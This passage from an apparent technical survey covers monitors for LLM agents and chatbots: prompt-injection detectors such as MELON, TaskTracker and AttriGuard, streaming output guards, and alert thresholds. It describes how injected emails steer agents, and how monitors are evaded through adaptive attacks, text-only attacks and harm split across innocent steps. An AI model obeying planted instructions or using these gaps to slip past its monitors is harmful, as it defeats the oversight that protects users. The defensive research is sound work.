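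Any passage with a score above zero goes to the judge. When the proposed tool was expected, ActGuard instead searches the outside text for the call's arguments, such as an address, and sends the matching passages to the judge. If the judge confirms an injection, ActGuard hides those passages and the agent proposes a new action. In an experiment on everyday tasks, removing the search for arguments raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 3.0% to 24.5%.

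### Compare activations before and after the agent reads

A probe can raise an alert before the agent proposes anything. Abdelnabi and colleagues' method, TaskTracker, reads the model's activations twice, once when the model has only the user's request and again after it has read the outside text. The probe scores the difference:

*Δ* = *a*(request + outside text) − *a*(request)

In the inbox example, the first reading reflects a request for a summary. The second reading should be similar if the messages are ordinary. But if a message tells the assistant to forward an invoice, that adds another task, which shifts the activations. A logistic regression trained on clean and poisoned texts turns *Δ* into a score.

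The method requires the monitored model to process an additional prompt, an instruction to list the requests it is about to carry out, but it needs no second model or generated text. An operator could compute the first set of activations once per request and reuse it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained probes on harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on jailbreaks and malicious requests. In tests on six models, they reported AUROCs of at least 0.99 for their best probes. On a harder private dataset with long documents and subtler injections, the AUROC fell to 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989.

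The shift was similar in size whether or not the model obeyed the injection. The probe therefore detects exposure to an injected instruction, and it may raise an alert even if the assistant ignores the instruction and writes a good summary. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses this kind of alert to start a reasoning step instead of blocking the agent.

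Later work showed that a test can easily overstate what a probe has learned. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes on six open models running AgentDojo tasks. These probes read the activations at one point instead of taking a difference. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in text length and position in the conversation. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

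Kale and Vishwanath then built harder harmless cases. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. A "look-alike" is formatted like an attack but contains a harmless notice. They also tested harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. As a remedy, they added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data. The table gives medians over the six models, first for applications the probe saw in training and then for new ones.

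| Share flagged | Standard probe, seen | Improved probe, seen | Standard probe, new | Improved probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The first three rows use a threshold of 0.5, and the last uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within each application, so some of the detection in seen applications may come from memorised details. The third row matters most for an email assistant, because inboxes contain many instructions from one person to another. Even the improved probe flagged a third of these instructions in seen applications.

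TaskTracker's subtraction removes much of the effect of the user's request, but not the effects of the outside text's length and formatting. TaskTracker would therefore need the same test with clean twins and look-alikes before an operator relied on it for agents. A detector can rank AgentDojo runs well and still catch nothing when false alarms are limited to 5%.

### Run the agent again with the request masked

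If the planted line caused the assistant to forward the invoice, the assistant should propose the same action even when it cannot see the user's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a monitor with four steps:

1. The assistant reads the inbox and proposes its next action as usual.
2. The same model receives the messages again, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. The prompt tells it to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
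3. The monitor stores every tool call from this masked run. It keeps earlier calls too, because the masked run has no other work to do and may reach the attacker's task sooner.
4. The monitor turns the calls from both runs into embeddings and compares them. If a proposed call has a similarity above 0.8 to any stored call, the monitor raises an alert and stops the agent.

With the planted line, both runs propose forwarding the invoice. With ordinary messages, the masked run should propose no tool calls. The monitor does not raise an alert merely because the masked run proposes a tool call, since many injections do not affect the real run.

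The alert comes after the agent proposes an action and before the software executes it. The method roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can happen at the same time. In He and colleagues' measurements, the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 16.6 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.2 to 29.5 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B.

AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own monitor, keeps the request and weakens the outside text instead. A language model rewrites commands in that text as neutral descriptions, so "You must forward the invoice" becomes something like "The text states that the invoice should be forwarded." The agent's model then chooses its next action again, with the same earlier actions in its history. AttriGuard treats an action as suspicious if it disappears in the rerun. If the rerun calls the same tool with different arguments, a judge decides whether the original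 call still fits the request. AttriGuard blocks only the suspicious call, so the agent can carry on with the summary.

*CausalArmor* (2026) uses a similar comparison. It removes parts of the input to measure their influence and activates its defence when a passage of outside text influences the action more than the user's request does.

### Effects on attacks and useful work

For each of the three monitors, the table gives pairs of figures, first for the agent without the monitor and then for the same agent with it. The AgentDojo rows average results over four kinds of attack. AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues, has longer tasks, and its row covers one kind of attack.

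| Monitor and agent model | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% | not reported |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 42.7% → 52.3% | 11.5 → 32.4 |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 47.7% → 48.0% | 14.2 → 41.2 |
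| ActGuard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentDyn | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 53.5 → 105.7 |

All three stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the rows can't be used to rank them because the attacks, models and tasks differ. Results for the same monitor can also vary a lot between papers. On Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues found that MELON cut the attack success rate from 28.5% to 1.3%. He and colleagues, using a different mix of attacks, found a fall from 15.5% to only 10.5%. Attacks also succeed more often when attackers study a monitor and adapt their text to it, and the increase is much larger for some monitors than for others.

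An alert can prevent the user's task from being completed. Against the strongest attack on GPT-4o, MELON cut the attack's success rate from 51.0% to 1.0%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 54.1% to 32.9% because MELON stops the agent after an alert. ActGuard removes the planted text and lets the agent continue, so agents under attack completed more tasks with it than without it. This improvement depends on an accurate judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 87.5% of the passages flagged as malicious were malicious. With GPT-4o-mini, only 69.0% were, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%.

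MELON raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, or 9.3%. If one task in 1,000 were under attack, that rate would produce about 93 false alarms for each correct alert. Agents completed 12 fewer harmless tasks with MELON, so at least three of the losses had another cause, such as variation between runs. Variation also affects AttriGuard, because a legitimate action may be missing from the rerun by chance. With AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 tool calls.

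Monitors that compare tool calls can also miss attacks that work through the agent's written answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that about 73% achieved their goal this way. For example, a planted line could make the agent's summary recommend a fraudulent supplier, with no tool call to compare. AttriGuard's 0% does not cover such attacks, because He and colleagues excluded them from their AgentDojo tests.

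### Tasks that tell the agent to follow a document

Suppose the user says, "Deal with the requests in my inbox." Forwarding an invoice because a message asks for it may then be what the user wants. The masked rerun would still raise an alert, because the message causes the action.

All nine of MELON's false alarms came from tasks like this, such as completing a to-do list on a web page. Zhu et al. argue that these alerts point to real security risks, since anyone who can edit the page controls the agent. But the user asked for the work, so the alerts are still false alarms under a norm based on the user's task. He et al. excluded tasks that hand an action over entirely to outside text, along with attacks that work only through text. This removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

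Partial delegation is more common and harder to avoid. He et al. give the example of an agent that must email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of them gets the email, but emailing Carol would depart from the task. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by how much they leave open. Only 18 specify everything, while 30 leave some argument open and 12 leave the action itself open. An operator can narrow the problem by stating which sources may supply which details, for example by requiring forwarding addresses to come from the user's contacts.

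In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences can separate useful instructions from irrelevant ones. They moved necessary information out of software tasks and into a file the agent would probably read, next to an unrelated instruction, such as a request to save the operating system version. With GPT-5.4 mini and no defence, the agent followed the unrelated instruction in 65% of runs and completed 36% of tasks. A defence that rewrites tool outputs cut the first figure to 3%, but it also removed the useful information, so the agent completed only 1% of tasks. Task Shield did much better, with 7% and 33%, but did not repeat this success with two other models. It uses the protected model to judge relevance, so it works poorly when that model confuses the two kinds of instruction.

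### Plans that legitimately change

Some defences generate a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything, then block any action outside that plan. This would stop the invoice from being forwarded. It would also stop the assistant from opening a shared drive to finish the summary if one of the unread messages contained only a link to a document there.

AgentDojo hardly tests this problem, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Every task in AgentDyn requires this, and every task includes helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o and no defence, agents completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks when there was no attack. They completed none with CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program, and 30.0% with DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve changes. No attacks succeeded against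 CaMeL, but that security isn't useful when agents can't complete any tasks.

ActGuard's step-by-step predictions adapt better than complete plans because the agent updates them after each tool output. Wang and colleagues found that, without attacks, these predictions matched the agent's behaviour 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, while complete plans matched 10% to 16% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, since a complete plan has to get many steps right. The predictions were still wrong often enough that blocking every unexpected tool would disrupt many ordinary tasks, so ActGuard examines unexpected tool calls more closely instead of blocking them automatically.

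### Harm spread over several innocent steps

An attacker can also split the harmful action into parts. One message might lead the assistant to save the attacker's address as a contact called "Finance", which looks routine. Many steps later, another message might suggest sending the invoice to Finance. If the user has asked the assistant to pass invoices to the finance team, a judge that sees only the user's request and the latest call will probably approve the call.

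A judge that also reads earlier steps could notice where the address came from. The guard with a memory of 20 steps would lose that information if the assistant had saved the contact 25 steps earlier. ActGuard searches all earlier tool outputs for the arguments of a call, but a search for "Finance" might find only the harmless-looking contact entry and miss the message that created it. Recording the source of every saved contact or file would let the monitor treat the address as outside text, however late the assistant used it.

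Current benchmarks provide little evidence about such long attacks. The average task takes 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and 7.1 in AgentDyn, so most runs end before a 20-step memory fills.

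## Check the response while it is being written

A chatbot's answer usually reaches the user in pieces, whereas an agent's tool call is complete by the time a monitor judges it. A chatbot monitor must therefore either judge unfinished text or make the user wait for the full answer.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The next words could be a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A monitor that raises an alert here will interrupt some harmless chemistry lessons, but one that waits for certainty may let part of the procedure through.

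### Labels for whole responses, decisions on beginnings

Most training data has one label per response, so when a harmful response begins harmlessly, as many do, its opening is mislabelled. The weighted loss in Anthropic's probe is one way to address this. Another is to mark the onset of harm and label everything before it acceptable. Training only on complete responses would avoid the mislabelling, but it would not teach the monitor when to stop a response.

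Marking where the harm begins helps only if the training responses contain acceptable text before it. Lenin and colleagues trained a first version of their guard on 478,532 responses, about 145,000 of them harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful responses had any acceptable text before the harm, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. To check for this, they tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one acceptable and one harmful. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

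They then generated 106,043 further responses. Each harmful one was paired with an acceptable one that answered the same prompt in similar words, and about half of the harmful ones opened with acceptable text. The pairing matters because the guard can otherwise learn to classify whole topics as safe. This happened in an earlier attempt, when the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but detection fell by 17 points.

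After the guard was trained on the new pairs, its average F1 on six public tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. Some of this gain may not carry over to other traffic, because the developers designed the new responses partly by studying the guard's errors on those same six tests. The guard still missed 30% of the harmful responses in one of the tests, WildGuardTest.

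### Tokens, chunks, sentences or the whole response

An operator can check the response after every token, after a fixed number of tokens, after every sentence, or once at the end. The table compares these options for a 600-token response with sentences of about 25 tokens.

| Unit | Checks | Context at each check | Steadiness of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 600 | May stop in the middle of a phrase | Lowest, so most monitors require more than one suspicious token |
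| 20-token chunk | 30 | May stop in the middle of a sentence | Higher, but a boundary can separate a warning from what it warns about |
| Sentence | 24 | Complete statements | Higher still, though long sentences delay the check |
| Whole response | 1 | Everything | A single verdict, with nothing to revise |

More frequent checks take more compute mainly because an ordinary guard model rereads the answer from the beginning each time. For a 600-token answer checked every 20 tokens, it reads 20 + 40 + … + 600 = 9,300 tokens, about 15 times the length of the answer. With a check after every token, it reads 180,300 tokens, about 300 times the length. A guard built for streaming keeps its earlier computations, so it processes each token only once.

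A detector's verdict can fluctuate from one token to the next. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares judging a response by the score at its last token with flagging it if any token looks harmful, using the same detectors. For a small classifier built on the language model T5, F1 on one dataset was 71.1 under the first rule and 41.0 under the second. Smoothing the scores or requiring several high scores in a row helps, but a rule that requires a long run cannot catch a very short harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues therefore use a guard that raises an alert if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70.

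Yu, Wang and colleagues argue in *SentGuard* (2026) that sentences are the best unit to check, because single tokens carry too little meaning and whole responses arrive too late. Their own results suggest that how a guard model is trained matters at least as much as the unit it checks. They tested two versions of Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025), one that judges complete responses and one that scores each token. On acceptable responses that included the model's reasoning, the whole-response version raised a false alarm at some point in 45.4% of cases, compared with 12.6% for the token version.

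### Three rules for releasing text

The operator must also decide what the user sees while a check is running. The software can hold the whole answer until it passes, release each chunk of text once that chunk passes, or release each token as it is generated and withdraw the text if an alert follows.

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, so that a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds, and each check takes 80 milliseconds.

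| Release rule | Wait for the first text | Delay at the end | Text shown from a bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | Just over 12 seconds | 0.08 seconds | None |
| One 20-token chunk behind | 0.48 seconds | 0.08 seconds | None |
| Release at once | 0.02 seconds | None | Up to 24 tokens |

With *n* tokens per chunk, *v* tokens per second and a check of *c* seconds, the second and third rows come from:

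wait for the first text = *n*/*v* + *c* = 20/50 + 0.08 = 0.48 seconds

tokens shown = *n* + *v* × *c* = 20 + 50 × 0.08 = 24

The 24 tokens are the bad chunk plus the four tokens the model writes during the check. Smaller chunks reduce both the wait and the number of tokens shown. With five tokens per chunk, the wait is 0.18 seconds and immediate release shows at most nine tokens, but the monitor has to run 120 checks and has less new text to assess in each one.

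The table assumes that the monitor detects the harm in the chunk where it begins. If the harm begins in the fifth chunk and the monitor detects it only in the seventh, the user sees 40 harmful tokens under the one-chunk rule and up to 64 under immediate release. Holding back one chunk prevents users from seeing harmful text while a check runs, but they will still see it if the monitor can't detect the harm until a later chunk.

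Withdrawing the text afterwards helps only if nobody has read or copied it and no program has acted on it.

### When parallel checks form a queue

Under the one-chunk rule, the model writes the next chunk while the monitor checks the last one. If a check takes less time than writing a chunk, only the final check adds any time at the end. If it takes longer, chunks start to queue. For *N* chunks:

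delay at the end = *c* + (*N* − 1) × max(0, *c* − *n*/*v*)

In the example, a chunk takes 400 milliseconds to write, so an 80-millisecond check never causes a queue. A guard that needed 500 milliseconds would fall 100 milliseconds further behind with each chunk, and the 600-token answer would end 3.4 seconds late. Chunks of 30 tokens would remove the queue, because they take 600 milliseconds to write, but the reader would wait 1.1 seconds for the first text.

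Yu and colleagues simulated checking a response while the model writes it, using an average response of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and a 36-millisecond check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote each chunk in about 31 milliseconds, faster than it could be checked, so checks queued and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation uses the average check time, so it leaves out the slower checks when a server is busy.

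A guard can also fall behind the model it monitors even when its published time per token is short. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token when their guard follows 64 responses at once. They get this figure by dividing a 23.7-millisecond step by 64, so it measures the guard's total throughput rather than the delay for each response. The guard checks one token of each response every 23.7 milliseconds, or about 42 tokens a second. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the guard would finish a 600-token answer about 2.2 seconds late. Checking two tokens of each response per step would probably solve the problem, since much of the step is fixed overhead.

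Probes such as Li, Wu and colleagues' Kelp avoid most of this work. Kelp raised the time to write 1,024 tokens from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from partial text. They first made FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label on every token. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or benign. In the harmful sentences, software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left function words such as "of" unmarked. The researchers discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole response. In the remaining harmful responses, about 46% of sentences and a third of words are labelled harmful.

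During training, the monitor produces a score for each token and another for the complete response. An additional loss keeps them consistent:

loss = −ln(1 − *w* + *w* × *m*)

Here *w* is the score for the whole response and *m* is the highest score of any token. If *w* is 0.9 and *m* is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If *m* is also 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The loss therefore trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score when the whole response has a high score, so the response score shapes the token scores. In use, the monitor produces only the token scores.

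The monitor stops the response once *k* tokens have scored above the threshold, whether or not they are consecutive. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 84% to 98% and the detection rate falls from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long acceptable response has more chances to reach *k* than a short one.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on whole responses and tested them on both complete and partial text. The table covers monitors with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

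| Training and test | Harmful caught, 1.5B | Acceptable flagged, 1.5B | Harmful caught, 7B | Acceptable flagged, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole responses | 98.3% | 1.9% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on whole responses, tested on partial text | 98.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, partial text | 98.0% | 2.1% | 97.2% | 2.3% |

Almost all the errors caused by the mismatch between training and use are false alarms. The 7B classifier flagged more than a third of acceptable responses when it judged them in progress. Training on token labels reduced that to 2.3%.

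On average, the Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It stopped about half of the responses within the first 10% of tokens and more than 80% of the responses within the first 30%. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 400 words, so a user who sees text immediately would typically read around 75 words before the monitor stopped the response.

These results probably overstate the monitor's performance. Automated services supplied many of the labels, and discarding responses with contradictory labels removed many of the hard cases. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B monitor on three public datasets of responses and found an average F1 of 74.5, compared with about 97 on FineHarm's harmful responses.

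### What later monitors change

Qwen3Guard's streaming version has become the usual point of comparison. To find where the harm begins in a harmful training response, its developers sampled continuations from each possible opening segment and chose the shortest segment whose continuations were mostly harmful. A language model then confirmed the choice. The monitor raises an alert after two unsafe tokens in a row. It loses some accuracy because it has to decide early. On six public tests, the 8B streaming version averaged an F1 of 80.4, compared with 83.6 for the whole-response version of the same size.

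In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast harm from the beginning of a response. For each beginning in the training data, four language models write four continuations each, a guard model scores the 16 results for harm, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average score. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but if 12 of its 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. By learning from such targets, StreamGuard can stop a response before any instruction appears.

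Forecasting makes immediate release safer, but an alert then means only that the response is likely to become harmful. In the bomb example, a quarter of the continuations are harmless, so a monitor that always stopped there would be wrong a quarter of the time. The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful responses before the end of the first harmful sentence when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. Training on the worst of the continuations instead of the average reduced misses from 4.9% to 3.8%, but raised false alarms on harmless answers to alarming questions from 4.5% to 6.8%.

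Kelp needs labels only for whole responses. It keeps a running memory of the evidence and updates it at each token:

new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × new evidence

The detector computes *z* from the text so far. If the old memory is 0.2 and the new evidence is 0.9, a *z* of 0.1 gives 0.27 and a *z* of 0.8 gives 0.76. A strong sign of harm can therefore change the score at once, while a weak one barely moves it. In training, Li, Wu and colleagues treat the first ten tokens of every response as acceptable, give the last ten the label of the whole response, and penalise scores that jump about or fall. When any token could trigger an alert, rather than only the last, F1 on one dataset dropped from 84.3 to 50.9 without these rules, but only from 84.6 to 83.3 with them. The weakness is the assumption about the first ten tokens, since some answers are harmful from the start and a few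 end within those ten tokens.

Fang and colleagues use no token labels. Their monitor, NExT-Guard, passes the activations of an existing guard model through a sparse autoencoder and selects about 32 features that are much more active in harmful examples than in safe ones. It then adds up their activity at each token, weighted by how well each feature separates the two groups. When a policy changes, the operator can select new features without relabelling any tokens.

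SentGuard is trained on the beginnings of responses, each cut off at the end of a sentence, with more examples taken from around the first harmful sentence. On WildGuardTest, this training raised the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. The software holds back each sentence until it passes the guard's check.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. When a fast monitor flags a token, a second process predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole response and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the response only if the second process also classifies it as unsafe. For example, the fast monitor might flag the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses, and the second process can then overrule it. The model keeps writing during the second check, so an operator who releases text immediately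 shows more of a harmful answer before the system blocks it.

The table lists the main gains. The earlier monitor is a streaming version of Qwen3Guard in every row except Kelp's, where it is RoBERTa, a small text classifier.

| Monitor | Measure | Earlier monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | Harmful responses missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Kelp | F1 when any token can trigger an alert | 76.6 | 83.3 |
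| NExT-Guard | Average F1 on three datasets | 77.0 | 84.3 |
| SentGuard | Harmful responses caught within two sentences | 69.6% | 90.5% |
| SentGuard | Acceptable responses flagged | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| FreoStream | Harmless requests refused | 28.4% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream | Successful jailbreaks | 17.2% | 12.5% |

The tests differ, so the rows do not rank the monitors, and some averages hide large differences between datasets. NExT-Guard's whole advantage comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the earlier monitor scored 63.7. On BeaverTails it scored 81.2, below the earlier monitor's 84.6. SentGuard's false positive rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% across five datasets. FreoStream's second look accounts for the fall in refusals, while the fall in jailbreaks comes from changes to the fast monitor's training. Without the second look, the system refused 28.7% of harmless requests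 and let through 12.0% of jailbreaks.

### When an early alert is a bad sign

A monitor that stops harmful responses early might have recognised the harm quickly, or it might have judged only the prompt. Most measures of speed reward both. Kavumba and colleagues tested timing on 813 responses, all harmful, and in 91% of them the first sentence was already harmful. A monitor that flagged every response at its first token would get a perfect score on that test. SentGuard stopped harmful responses in WildGuardTest after an average of 4.7% of their tokens, which shows how much text it prevented but not whether the harm had begun.

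Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses and compared it with the point where each monitor stopped the response. The Streaming Content Monitor and the 8B streaming version of Qwen3Guard both tended to stop before the harm began. NExT-Guard's stops were closer to the marked points. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to isolated keywords, while the paired answers in *HaloGuard 2.0* suggest that the prompt is another cause. A monitor that reacts to either will also stop acceptable answers to alarming questions. An operator can check for this by measuring delay from the onset of harm instead of from the start of the response, and by including acceptable answers to the same prompts.

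### How two cloud platforms offer the choice

Microsoft and Amazon sell access to language models with filters attached. Both buffer responses by default but let customers choose immediate release.

By default, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, collects a chunk of text, filters it and then releases it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends this default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, provided the customer can remove text that has already appeared.

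Microsoft guarantees the alert within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At roughly four characters a token, that is 250 tokens, which a model generating 50 tokens a second produces in five seconds. This is about ten times the exposure in the worked example. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked response to a request for song lyrics, the alert covers almost 1,000 characters.

The filter also reports how far it has checked. A customer could use that position to display only checked text, but the text would then appear one chunk behind instead of immediately. Microsoft warns that its promise to cover customers against copyright claims may not apply to protected material that the filter flags after release. In either mode, customers pay for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it.

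The modes in Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), are called synchronous and asynchronous. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that asynchronous responses may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes and the service blocks the remaining chunks. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information, such as phone numbers, because the software has to hold the text to replace it before the user sees it. A company that relies on masking to protect personal data therefore has to accept the delay of synchronous mode.

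For agents on Bedrock, customers can also set the chunk size. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default is one check every 50 characters, or about 12 tokens. A 600-token answer would need about 48 checks. With a larger interval, there are fewer calls to the filter and the text arrives in bigger pieces.

### Hidden reasoning and tool calls

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Many services hide this reasoning, and hidden text needs no release rule. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the user waits 20 seconds with or without a monitor, and checking the complete reasoning once adds only the time that check takes. The monitor can therefore judge the reasoning as a whole and avoid the errors that come from partial text. Checking along the way can still save computation by stopping harmful reasoning before the model finishes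 it.

However, reasoning is harder to judge than ordinary answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes it as often informal, unstructured and long. On a hand-labelled test of reasoning and responses, the 4B whole-response version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 84.0, compared with 71.4 for WildGuard and 59.3 for Llama Guard 4. A model may also discuss a harmful request in detail before refusing it. In Yu and colleagues' test with reasoning included, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4% of acceptable responses at some point, and WildGuard 45.2%. SentGuard, which was trained on the same kind of data, flagged about 5%.

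The software can also easily hold each tool call until a judge approves it. Checking a partly written call is rarely worthwhile. If the email assistant starts to write a call that forwards an invoice, the judge can't decide whether to approve it without the recipient's address.

The checks take time, and the delay grows with the number of steps. Tasks in AgentDyn average 7.1 steps, so a judge that takes two seconds per step adds about 14 seconds to a task. An operator could save some of that time by running harmless steps, such as opening a message, during the check and discarding the result if an alert follows. That would not be safe for making a payment or sending an email. It would also be risky for opening a web page, because an attacker can get the agent to put private data in the address, and requesting the page then sends the data to the attacker.

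## Set the alert threshold

A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms. To choose a threshold, the operator can compare how bad a missed harm is with how bad a false alarm is, or set a limit on false alarms and catch as much harm as that limit allows.

### Weigh the costs or fix a budget

Suppose a response has a probability *p* of being harmful, a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*. Letting the response through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The alert is cheaper if:

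*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alert whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 1,000. Among responses right at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 alerts are false, but the operator accepts them because missing the one harmful response would be as bad as all 999 false alarms.

To use this rule, the operator must put misses and false alarms on one scale, which is hard when a missed response helps someone with a nerve agent. The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, however many there are, but a team that can review 500 alerts a day will get to the 501st late or not at all.

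The rule also works only if scores are true probabilities of harm, and raw scores seldom are. Suppose a detector learned from examples that were half harmful, while 1 in 10,000 live responses is harmful. A score of 0.91 then means that the evidence favours harm by about 10 to 1. Combined with live odds of 1 to 9,999, that gives a probability of about 0.1%, so the rule's threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a raw score of 0.91. If only 1 in 100,000 live responses is harmful, it corresponds to a raw score of 0.99. The operator therefore needs to know the base rate to set the threshold.

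A false positive budget avoids most of these demands. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) defines this as choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep the false positive rate at or below a limit, *α*. It uses only the order of the scores, and the operator can set the threshold from a sample of acceptable responses, without any harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues used this approach when they set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

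But a false-alarm budget doesn't guarantee any level of detection, and choosing one still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the earlier example of a million responses with 100 harmful ones, raising the budget from 0.05% to 0.1% adds about 500 false alarms. If the change catches five more harmful responses, it adds 100 false alarms for each. An operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm should accept that trade and probably raise the budget further.

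Even when the probabilities are accurate, a threshold on the probability of harm limits only the share of alerts that are wrong. It does not limit the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable responses that are flagged. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about failing agents that applies equally well to harm. Suppose 99% of responses have a 99.5% probability of being harmful, and the other 1% have a 50% probability. The operator wants a false positive rate of 1%, so the monitor flags every response with at least a 99% probability of harm. Of 10,000 responses, about 100 are acceptable, and about half of those are flagged. The false positive rate is therefore about 50%, although only 0.5% of the alerts are wrong.

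### Choose the unit before the number

A budget of 0.1% means little until the operator says what it is 0.1% of. If each check on an acceptable response has a false positive rate *f*, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An 800-token response checked every 20 tokens gets 40 checks. If each check has a false alert rate of 0.1%, 3.9% of acceptable responses would raise an alert. At a rate of 5% per check, ten checks are enough to flag 40% of acceptable responses. To keep the false alert rate per response at 0.1%, the rate per check would need to be about 0.0025%.

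Real checks on one response overlap, so their errors are not independent. Gao points out that the false alarm rate per check then gives only a wide range for the rate per response. With 40 checks at 0.1% each, the rate per response could be as low as 0.1%, if the same responses trigger false alarms on every check, or as high as 4%, if no two false alarms fall on the same response. More data on single checks will not narrow this range. The operator can avoid the problem by recording only the highest score in each response and using those scores to set the threshold.

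The best unit for setting the threshold is the one at which a false alarm does harm. If an alert ends the conversation, the unit is the conversation, and the operator should use the highest score in each one. If an alert makes a reviewer open an agent's whole task, the unit is the task, including any retries. The labelled examples used to choose the threshold, called the calibration set, must consist of the same units.

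### Set the threshold with safe examples

Schirmer and colleagues give two ways to set a threshold from a calibration set. Their scores measure safety, so they alert when the score *s* falls below a level *λ*. This is the same as alerting when suspicion, 1 − *s*, exceeds *t* = 1 − *λ*. They look for the highest *λ* that stays within the budget, which gives the lowest *t*.

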